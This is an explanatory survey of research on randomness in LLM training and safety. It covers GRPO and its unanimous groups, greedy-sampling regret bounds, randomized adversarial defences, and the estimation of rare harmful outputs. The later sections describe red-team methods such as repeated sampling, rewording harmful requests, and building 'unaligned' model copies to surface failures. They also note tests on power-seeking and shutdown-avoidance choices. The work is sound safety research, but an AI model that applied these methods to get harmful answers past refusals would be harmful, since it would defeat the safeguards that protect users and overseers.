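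Unanimous success does less harm, since the model has little left to learn from that prompt, but it can still stop training if the set of prompts is small. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes an attempt to restore a model's refusals of harmful requests with GRPO. If all eight responses to a harmful request were correct refusals, they all received full reward and so provided no gradient. The model didn't learn when trained on 30 prompts, each used about 80 times, but it did with 1,000 prompts. The paper gives unanimous groups as the likely reason but doesn't report how many there were.

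Hard prompts rarely produce a gradient, but when they do, it can harm training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sorted problems by how often a small model solved them in eight tries. Training on medium problems helped most, and training on hard ones helped least. Training on only the easy and medium problems gave better results than training on the full set.

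The paper also trained the model on one problem at a time. Some hard problems improved its accuracy on other problems, while others left it less accurate than before training. On one geometry problem, the model answered 40 with no reasoning and got the full reward because 40 was correct. In a group of eight where every other answer is wrong, GRPO gives such a lucky guess an advantage of about 2.6, so the model learns to guess. More variety would produce more lucky guesses as well as more good solutions, and a program that checks only the final answer rewards both equally.

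### What developers have tried

The simplest remedy is to discard a group whose answers are all right or all wrong and draw another until one contains both. This takes many samples when the prompt is hard. At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight are mixed, so the model has to generate about 100 answers on average to get one mixed group.

Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, try to choose better prompts in advance. They train the model briefly on 512 prompts, then test it on every prompt, using four answers from before this training and four from after it. They favour prompts on which the model has gone from nearly always failing to succeeding sometimes. They prefer a prompt whose success rate rises from 5% to 20% over one that rises from 55% to 92%, because at 92% about half of all groups of eight answers would be unanimous again. The preparation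 adds about 15% to the number of answers the model has to write in the main run.

Yu and colleagues instead extract a signal from the unanimous groups. For each token in an answer, they measure how much more likely the current model makes it than a fixed reference model does. If all the answers are wrong, they lower the probability of the tokens the model has become more confident about, and if all are right, they raise it. In mixed groups, where the ordinary advantages still work, they give those advantages more weight on tokens the model was uncertain about, since these are often where lines of reasoning diverge.

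To add variety, Shen and colleagues have a much smaller model from another family write the first steps of a solution for 20% of prompts. The model in training then has to finish the solution. Another language model rated most of these openings as unhelpful or misleading. Openings from models of the same family were better but produced smaller gains, so the benefit seems to come from putting the model in unfamiliar positions.

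The table's first four rows come from Ellison and colleagues, the next four from Yu and colleagues, and the last two from Shen and colleagues. The three groups used different models and tests, so the figures are comparable only within each group's rows.

| Change to GRPO | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw unanimous groups | accuracy | 37.7% | 38.5% |
| Skip prompts that look uninformative | accuracy | 37.7% | 38.2% |
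| Choose prompts after a trial run | accuracy | 37.7% | 39.5% |
| Redraw groups and choose prompts | accuracy | 37.7% | 40.1% |
| Raise the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 | accuracy | 18.1% | 18.9% |
| Sample ten answers instead of eight | accuracy | 18.1% | 19.1% |
| Entropy-based advantages, 3B model | accuracy | 18.1% | 22.9% |
| Entropy-based advantages, 7B model | accuracy | 27.1% | 30.3% |
| Openings from a weaker model | accuracy | 38.3% | 39.0% |
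| Openings from a weaker model | solved within 128 tries | 67.8% | 70.7% |

Most of the gains are small. The largest come from entropy-based advantages, but Yu and colleagues changed several things at once and used a single random seed, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the unanimous groups. Openings from a weaker model recovered more than half of the drop in the 128-try score caused by ordinary training, but the untrained model still scored higher, at 72.2%. The extra entropy also appeared mostly early in training and later faded.

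Simply making the model sample more randomly did little. *STARE* (2026) likewise reports that a higher temperature delays the fall in entropy but does not prevent it. A practical first step is to record the share of unanimous groups from the start of training, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends, because the usual charts can look normal after the model has stopped learning.

### Does greedy sampling suffice?

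Theorists disagree about whether preference training needs deliberate exploration or can rely on the model's own sampling. Both sides usually assume that the developer wants to maximize

expected reward − (1/η) × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the model's policy and π₀ is a reference policy, usually the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. A small η means a heavy penalty for moving away. The best policy gives each answer a a probability proportional to

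π₀(a) × exp(η × R(a))

If the reference policy randomizes, so does the best policy. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, with rewards 1 and 0. With η = 2, the best policy gives the better answer 88% of the time and the worse one 12%. With η = 50, it is still formally random, but it gives the worse answer only about twice in 10²² draws, too rarely for anyone to see it.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner needs no special exploration under this objective. In each round, their algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and another from the reference policy, and a rater compares them. The algorithm then updates its estimate of the raters' preferences and switches to the policy that would be best if the estimate were exact. Wu and colleagues call the algorithm greedy because it adds no bonus for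 uncertainty, unlike the upper-confidence-bound algorithm described earlier. The policy still draws its answers at random, so "greedy" doesn't mean running the model at temperature zero.

With rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate for the best policy gives each answer between 1/exp(η) and exp(η) times the probability that the reference gives it. The policy therefore never entirely stops sampling any answer. The regret bound is of order exp(η) × log T, multiplied by a measure of how complex the preferences may be. For a million comparisons, log T is about 14, while the √T in most bandit bounds is 1,000.

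*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about some algorithms that do explore deliberately. In its example, there are three possible answers. A has a reward of 1, B and C have rewards of 0, and the reference policy gives each a third of the time. VPO, the algorithm analysed, draws both answers in each comparison from its current policy. It favours answers that might be much better than a fixed benchmark, and the benchmark in this example mostly gives A.

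The first comparison leaves out A with probability (2/3)², or 4/9. VPO then has no data comparing B or C with A, so it treats both as promising and gives A a probability of at most exp(−η), if the highest possible reward is 1. From then on, it almost always compares B with C, which reveals nothing about A. With probability at least 16%, it loses at least half a point in every round after the first, for up to exp(η)/2 rounds. Over that period, its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

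The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues' algorithm would do well in this example because it draws one answer in each pair from the reference policy, which gives A a third of the time. Their bound also contains the same exponential factor that determines how long VPO fails. The table shows both for rewards between 0 and 1.

| η | Factor exp(η) in the greedy bound | Rounds for which VPO can fail |
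|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | the example doesn't apply |
| 5 | 148 | 74 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 11,000 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10²¹ |

Greedy sampling has a strong guarantee when the penalty is heavy, but when it is light, the bound is far larger than any regret the learner could have. Li and Yan note that for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, the best penalty weight was around 0.01 to 0.02. If rewards lay between 0 and 1, this would correspond to an η of 50 to 100, where the greedy theorem is of no practical use. Greedy sampling may still work at this setting, but the theorem can't guarantee it.

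The penalty also lowers the standard the learner has to meet. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in a million tries. With η = 1, the best policy under the penalty gives it at most about 2.7 times in a million, so a learner that never finds it has almost no regret. The theorem is reassuring if the developer wants the model to stay close to the reference, but much less so if the penalty is only meant to keep training stable.

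In the version of the theorem that uses Bradley-Terry rewards, Wu and colleagues also assume that the rewards lie between 0 and 1, so raters never prefer one answer to another more than about 73% of the time. For a question with a single correct answer, the preference should be much stronger, and this can make comparisons uninformative. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference nearly always gives a poor answer, and two much better answers differ in reward by 2. If the algorithm draws one answer in each comparison from the reference, as Wu and colleagues' does, either good answer wins nearly every time, so the learner can't find out which of the two is better. Li and Yan prove this for an algorithm with an exploration bonus, so their proof doesn't directly apply to the greedy algorithm, but raters' choices would be just as uninformative there.

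Their remedy is to compare answers from the two most recent policies. The opponent improves along with the policies, so the comparisons stay close. The regret then grows polynomially in every parameter instead of exponentially, though they prove this only for a single repeated prompt. For a penalty weight of 0.02, it grows roughly as √T. Chen and colleagues remove the exponential dependence on the range of rewards in a similar way, by keeping one policy as the opponent for a while and then replacing it with the improved policy. Both methods still sample from language models, so in practice one must choose which model supplies the second answer.

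### When preferences shift

All these results, and Di and colleagues' guarantee against a limited number of flipped labels, assume that the raters' preferences stay fixed. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) drops this assumption. In its setting, an adversary fixes in advance how likely each of K items is to beat every other item in each of T rounds. The learner shows two items per round and finds out only which one won. An item's Borda score in a round is its chance of beating another item picked at random. Regret compares the average score of the two items shown with the score of the item that has the highest total over all rounds.

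For K items and T rounds, the best achievable regret is provably of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 21,500 for ten items and a million rounds, compared with about 3,200 for an ordinary adversarial bandit problem.

The rate is worse because the learner may have to keep showing items already identified as bad. Suppose A and B win equally often against each other, but A beats a poor item C slightly more often than B does. The learner can detect this difference only by showing C, which adds some loss each time. After n such rounds, its estimate is off by about 1/√n, which can add that much loss in each of the T rounds. The total loss is about n + T/√n. For a million rounds, this is near its lowest when n is about 10,000, where both terms are about 10,000. In general, setting n to T^(2/3) makes the total loss grow as T^(2/3).

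A learner that samples only the items it currently rates highly would show C too rarely. Saha and colleagues' algorithm therefore mixes exponential weights with a small uniform probability for every item. For ten items and a million rounds, their formula makes about 2.8% of draws uniform. The algorithm then estimates the scores by dividing each result by both items' probabilities of being drawn.

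A deterministic learner would do much worse, because an adversary that can predict each pair can make both items lose to all the others in that round. With ten items and a million rounds, a deterministic learner that always shows two different items would have a regret of at least 400,000. The algorithm's guarantee holds only if the adversary fixes the preferences in advance, so it doesn't cover raters who change their preferences after seeing the learner's earlier answers.

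Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, extend the game to tasks with several steps, where the pair that the learner shows also affects what happens next. A recommendation page, for example, shows a user two items, and the user's situation afterwards depends on both. With H steps per episode, S possible situations and T episodes, the best achievable regret is of order

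(H³SK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

once T is large enough. If the pairs had no effect on later steps, it would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), which is 2 for a task with eight steps. The extra cost arises because the comparison that reveals the best item may also lead to a bad situation for the rest of the episode. Their algorithm makes a uniformly random comparison with a fixed probability in every situation it reaches. For a language model that works as an agent, this would mean occasionally taking poor actions in the middle of a task, which could be much more costly than showing a rater a poor answer.

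### When the best policy is random

So far, randomness has been a way to get feedback, or a side effect of the penalty. With some preferences, the best policy is random even without a penalty and after the learner has learned everything. Suppose three groups of raters, equal in size, rank three answers as follows:

- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
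- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Every rater is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards can describe this cycle, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A.

Wu and colleagues follow a 2023 paper by Munos and colleagues in treating such cases as a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when raters prefer its answer. If we leave out the penalty, a policy's payoff is its probability of winning. A policy that always gives A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C, and any other fixed answer loses just as often to one of the alternatives. Suppose instead that a policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against C, it wins one third of the time when it draws A, two thirds when it draws B and half the time when it draws C, which averages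 to 50%. By symmetry, it also wins half the time against A and B, so no opponent can beat it more than half the time. This even mix is the game's equilibrium, the same kind of solution as in matching pennies.

If the developer kept retraining a deterministic policy to beat its predecessor, the policy would cycle from A to C to B and back to A without improving. Running the trained model at temperature zero would also move it away from the equilibrium, because it would always give the same answer, and some other answer beats that one two thirds of the time.

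This argument depends on judging a policy by how it does against its strongest rival. All three answers have the same Borda score, because each beats a randomly chosen alternative half the time, so always giving A would be fine by that measure. A policy also doesn't need to randomize if one answer beats every other, since it can always give that answer. A developer should therefore check the preference data for cycles before deciding that the model's answers have to vary after training.

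## Whether randomness helps red teams or attackers

With cyclic preferences, the best policy is random because every fixed answer loses to some other answer. Some researchers make a similar argument about classifiers that face adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has changed so slightly that a person would still classify them correctly but the classifier does not. Critics reply that randomness mostly helps attackers who can try again, and that it hinders red teams, who look for a system's failures before attackers find them.

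### Mixtures of classifiers

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with points on a line. Half the points are blue and lie at 0, and the rest are red, split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each point by up to 1 before the classifier sees it. One classifier labels everything left of −1/2 red and the rest blue, and another labels everything right of 1/2 red and the rest blue. Each gets a quarter of the points wrong without an attack and all of them wrong with one.

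Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between the two classifiers after the attacker has moved. The attacker can still move every red point to 0, where both classifiers label it blue. But it must move each blue point left or right, and only one classifier errs on each side, so half of these attacks fail. The error rate falls from 100% to 75%.

This mixture beats both of its parts, but not every deterministic classifier. One that labels everything blue is wrong only about the red points, which gives an error rate of 50%, and the attacker can't raise it. With two classes and a defender who can use any rule, no mixture beats the best deterministic classifier against this attacker. If a mixture labels x red with probability h(x), each threshold α between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic rule that labels x red when h(x) is above α. Against the mixture and each of these rules, the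 attacker does best to move a red point to where h is lowest and a blue point to where h is highest. The attacker's success rate against the mixture is therefore the average of its success rates over all thresholds, so at least one threshold rule does as well as the mixture or better. In the example, thresholds below 1/2 give an error rate of 100% and the others give 50%, which averages to 75%.

A mixture can still help if the defender has only a few trained networks to choose from, or if the attacker incurs a penalty for attacking. *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture performs better when the attacker can move each input only a short distance and incurs a penalty for the inputs it moves. The penalty may represent computation or the risk of detection.

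Suppose that moving a point costs the attacker 0.6 of what it gains from an error. An attack that always works is then worth making, but one that works half the time isn't. Every deterministic classifier still errs on at least half of the points:

- If it labels 0 red, it is wrong about all the blue points.
- If it labels everything between −1 and 1 blue, it is wrong about all the red points.
- If it labels 0 blue and some place between −1 and 1 red, the attacker can profitably make it wrong about every point.

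The defender can do better by tossing a fair coin to choose between a classifier that is right at all three positions and one that labels everything blue. Moving a blue point now causes an error only half the time, and moving a red point to 0 raises its chance of error only from 1/2 to 1. Neither move is worth making, so the attacker leaves the points where they are and the error rate is 25%.

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. Under one strong attack it classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for a single network trained to resist such attacks. Under another, the figures were 53% and 35%.

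### Attackers who can try again

Many attackers need to succeed only once and can submit the same input as often as they like. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that a random defence is always weaker against them. If it fails on an input with probability p each time, independently, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

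1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence draws fresh randomness on each attempt and fails on a given input with probability 0.001, an attacker who submits that input 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the defender instead drew one random seed at the start and kept it, the chance would be 0.1%, however often the attacker repeated the input.

Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a version that reuses the same noise every time. The random version was less robust once the attacker could submit the same image repeatedly, even with 100 copies per vote.

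The comparison assumes that the attacker keeps sending the same input. If the attacker sends 1,000 different inputs, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a failure, the fixed version also has a 63% chance of failing at least once, and any input that causes a failure then works every time. Repeating the exact same input stops helping the attacker if the operator computes each random draw from a secret seed and the input's contents, although a small change to the input then produces a new draw.

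Lucas and colleagues also asked whether random draws protect a defence whose workings the attacker knows. They fixed the seed in three published random defences. Smoothing was equally robust with and without fresh noise once each verdict used about five copies, and a defence based on an energy-based model performed almost identically in both versions. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise, but only 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and rotating three matched the random version, so none of the three defences needed fresh randomness.

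Fixing the seed also removes smoothing's formal guarantee. With fresh noise, one can prove that changing an image by less than a certain amount will not alter the verdict. The proof fails if the attacker knows the noise in advance.

The argument about evaluators is stronger. Many tests follow a classifier's gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect its errors. Random noise obscures these gradients, so when a test finds no failure, the defence may be strong or the noise may have misdirected the test. With a deterministic defence, evaluators can check by brute force, trying a grid of points along a few directions around each image. Lucas and colleagues did this for a deterministic defence that others had already broken. A single gradient-guided search found only 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, while the grid found 95%. On an undefended model, the figures were 92%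 and 98%, which suggests the defence had made its weaknesses harder for the usual test to find without removing them.

### Replacing fresh draws with a vote

A defender can often get the benefit of a random defence without randomizing at run time. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) draw t seeds in advance, run the random classifier once with each seed and take the majority vote. The resulting classifier is deterministic, and their guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the seeds.

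Take an image on which the random classifier errs with probability at most 1/2 − η, whatever version of it the attacker submits. For any one version, the chance that most of the seeds err shrinks exponentially as t grows. Adding up these chances over all |A| versions limits the chance that any of them fools the vote, so t has to grow only with the logarithm of |A|. The theorem uses

t = (100/η²) × ln(|A|/δ)

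With probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker can then fool the vote on at most a share δ of images, plus the images where the random classifier's error probability can reach 1/2 − η.

With a million versions, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 184,000 seeds, though a standard concentration bound gives only about 1,200. Images have far more possible versions. If the attacker can change each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight steps either way, the formula gives about 87 million seeds.

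In practice, a handful of fixed choices may be enough. Ahmadi and colleagues applied the idea to a defence that puts random filters into a neural network. A vote over 11 fixed sets of filters classified 63.0% of images correctly under one attack and 67.0% under another, compared with 62.5% and 65.9% for a vote over 30 fresh draws. But they trained a separate network for each fixed set, so the small gain may come from the extra training.

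The theorem doesn't cover the mixture that made attacks unprofitable, because that mixture is wrong about each red point exactly half the time. A vote over an odd number of draws from it would always match one of its two classifiers, each of which is wrong on at least half of the points. So a defence that usually works on each input doesn't need fresh randomness, but one that works only about half the time may need it.

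### When refusals change from run to run

When a language model samples its answers, its refusal of a harmful request is also a random defence. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much refusals vary. Four small open models each responded to 876 harmful requests, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and another language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. On average across the models, the five responses to the same request received differing labels for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

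The changes at temperature 0 come partly from numerical variation in the server and partly from the labelling model. In at least nine of the 81 changes for one of the four models, the labelling model gave different labels to identical texts. Across all temperatures and seeds, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once, but only 11.4% did if partial answers count as refusals. Requests for copyrighted text, where it is less clear that answering does harm, were by far the least stable.

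For Llama 3.1 8B, a single test differed from the majority of all 20 responses on about 7.5% of requests. When Larsen compared only responses generated at the same temperature, the rate was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

However, matching the majority is a weak standard for safety. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000, a single test will almost always produce a refusal and be counted as correct, but an attacker who tries 1,000 times will probably get an answer.

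Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a single test can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. They first took one answer, with the model always choosing the most likely token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

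| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column may be too high because an automated judge labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag about 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. These models are also much smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages may not apply to those.

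### Estimating failures before they occur

A red team can learn little from a deterministic model's refusal, because the answer doesn't show whether the model came close to complying. A model that samples its answers has some probability of failing on each request, which testers can estimate by repeating the request. A model that fails once in 100 tries is much more worrying than one that fails once in a million, although both would usually pass a single test.

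In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to predict failures that testing hasn't yet produced. They estimate the failure probability p of each test request, take the ten highest and fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of requests. On this line, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent of the highest failure probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest failure probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about one in 460 among 10,000 requests and one in 60 among 100,000.

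Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the combinations of sample sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the requests. They also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write the test requests. This choice was right 63% of the time, or 79% when the difference between the models was large. Always picking the more common winner would have been right 54% of the time.

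The method assumes that future requests resemble those in the test, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model. It also relies on only ten data points.

Estimating each probability can take many samples. If a request draws a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples will miss it 95% of the time. Angell and colleagues sample from a copy of the model altered to give harmful answers more often, then correct for the change with the inverse-propensity formula. Each harmful answer counts as its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. If the copy gives harmful answers half the time and the original once in 10,000, each one counts as about 1/5,000. The method matched estimates from direct sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

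In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to events as rare as one in a billion. They train the altered copy to produce the event more often, but penalize it for concentrating on only a few ways of doing so. For one type of event with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

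That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. But Yang and colleagues used small models and chose events whose true probabilities they could check, such as the appearance of particular tokens. Estimates for real failures could be much less accurate. If the altered copy almost never produces one kind of failure that the original does, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error won't be visible in the samples.

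### Reading the probabilities directly

A tester who can see a model's token probabilities may not need to sample. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues chose a particular harmful answer in advance and calculated its probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which takes one pass through the model. Finding a one-in-a-billion answer by sampling would take about a billion attempts.

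But a model can give the same dangerous information in many different words, and the probability of one wording may be a tiny part of the total. Testers can't feasibly add up the probabilities of every possible wording, so they still need samples to find out which harmful answers the model tends to give. When Jones and colleagues counted useful answers of any wording, they had to sample at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. The importance-sampling methods need samples, token probabilities, and access to the model's internals to build the altered copy. An outside tester who sees only the answers has to count failures among them.

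A developer who can read the probabilities can therefore get a graded signal even from a model that runs deterministically in deployment. Jones and colleagues also gave a model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many different system prompts. A model that always picks the likelier of two answers switches to the bad answer when that answer's probability passes 50%. If some prompts push this probability to 45%, the model still gives the good answer every time, but the developer can see that it is close to switching.

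### Does deterministic testing hide risks?

Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic tests miss rare failures. Angell and colleagues' figures for greedy and sampled answers show that this is true of models that sample their answers in deployment. It isn't true in general, because the risk depends on how the operator runs the model. If Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token in deployment, most of the harmful answers that turned up in 10,000 samples would never reach anyone. The remaining danger would come from requests the testers hadn't tried.

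Randomness in the deployed model spreads failures across more requests. Suppose 1,000 requests each have a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and attackers send each one 1,000 times. If the model samples afresh every time, it produces about 1,000 harmful answers, covering about 632 of the requests. If the operator fixes one seed, on average one request fails, but it fails all 1,000 times. Fixing the seed therefore reveals far less information to attackers, even though the average number of harmful answers is the same. Always choosing the most likely token should usually be safer than fixing a seed, since a rare failure tends to require an unlikely token.

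Joshi and colleagues point out that determinism makes a failure reliably repeatable once somebody has found it. That helps the developer, but it also lets an attacker share a request that works for everyone.

Sampling in deployment also gives attackers a graded signal, since they can count failures as testers do. But they are at a disadvantage because they have to send many requests, which the operator can notice and limit. The developer can instead test a private copy or read its probabilities.

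Testers can run that private copy with different settings for different tests. To measure how often users will see a failure, they should use the deployed settings. To find out which requests come close to causing a failure, they can sample at temperature 1 even if the deployed model will run at temperature 0.

Testers can randomize their requests whether or not the model randomizes its answers, and this may matter more than the model's randomness. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword harmful requests without trying to get around refusals, and found that this could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen 2.5 7B, rewording raised the estimated probability from zero to 14%. A red team that tests only one wording can therefore miss a large risk, even with thousands of samples.

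Testers can use random requests to estimate the probability of rare behaviour, even in a deterministic model. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) draw prompts from an explicit probability distribution, while the model under test always chooses the most likely token. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generate similar ones and repeat. They then multiply the probabilities of the stages to estimate the overall probability. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, four stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 prompts to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers.

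The method requires no access to the model beyond its answers. The prompts don't resemble what users write, so the results can be used to compare models but not to predict failures in deployment. All the randomness is in the choice of prompts, so if testers log and share their seed, anyone with access to the same model can repeat the test, as long as numerical variation doesn't change the answers.
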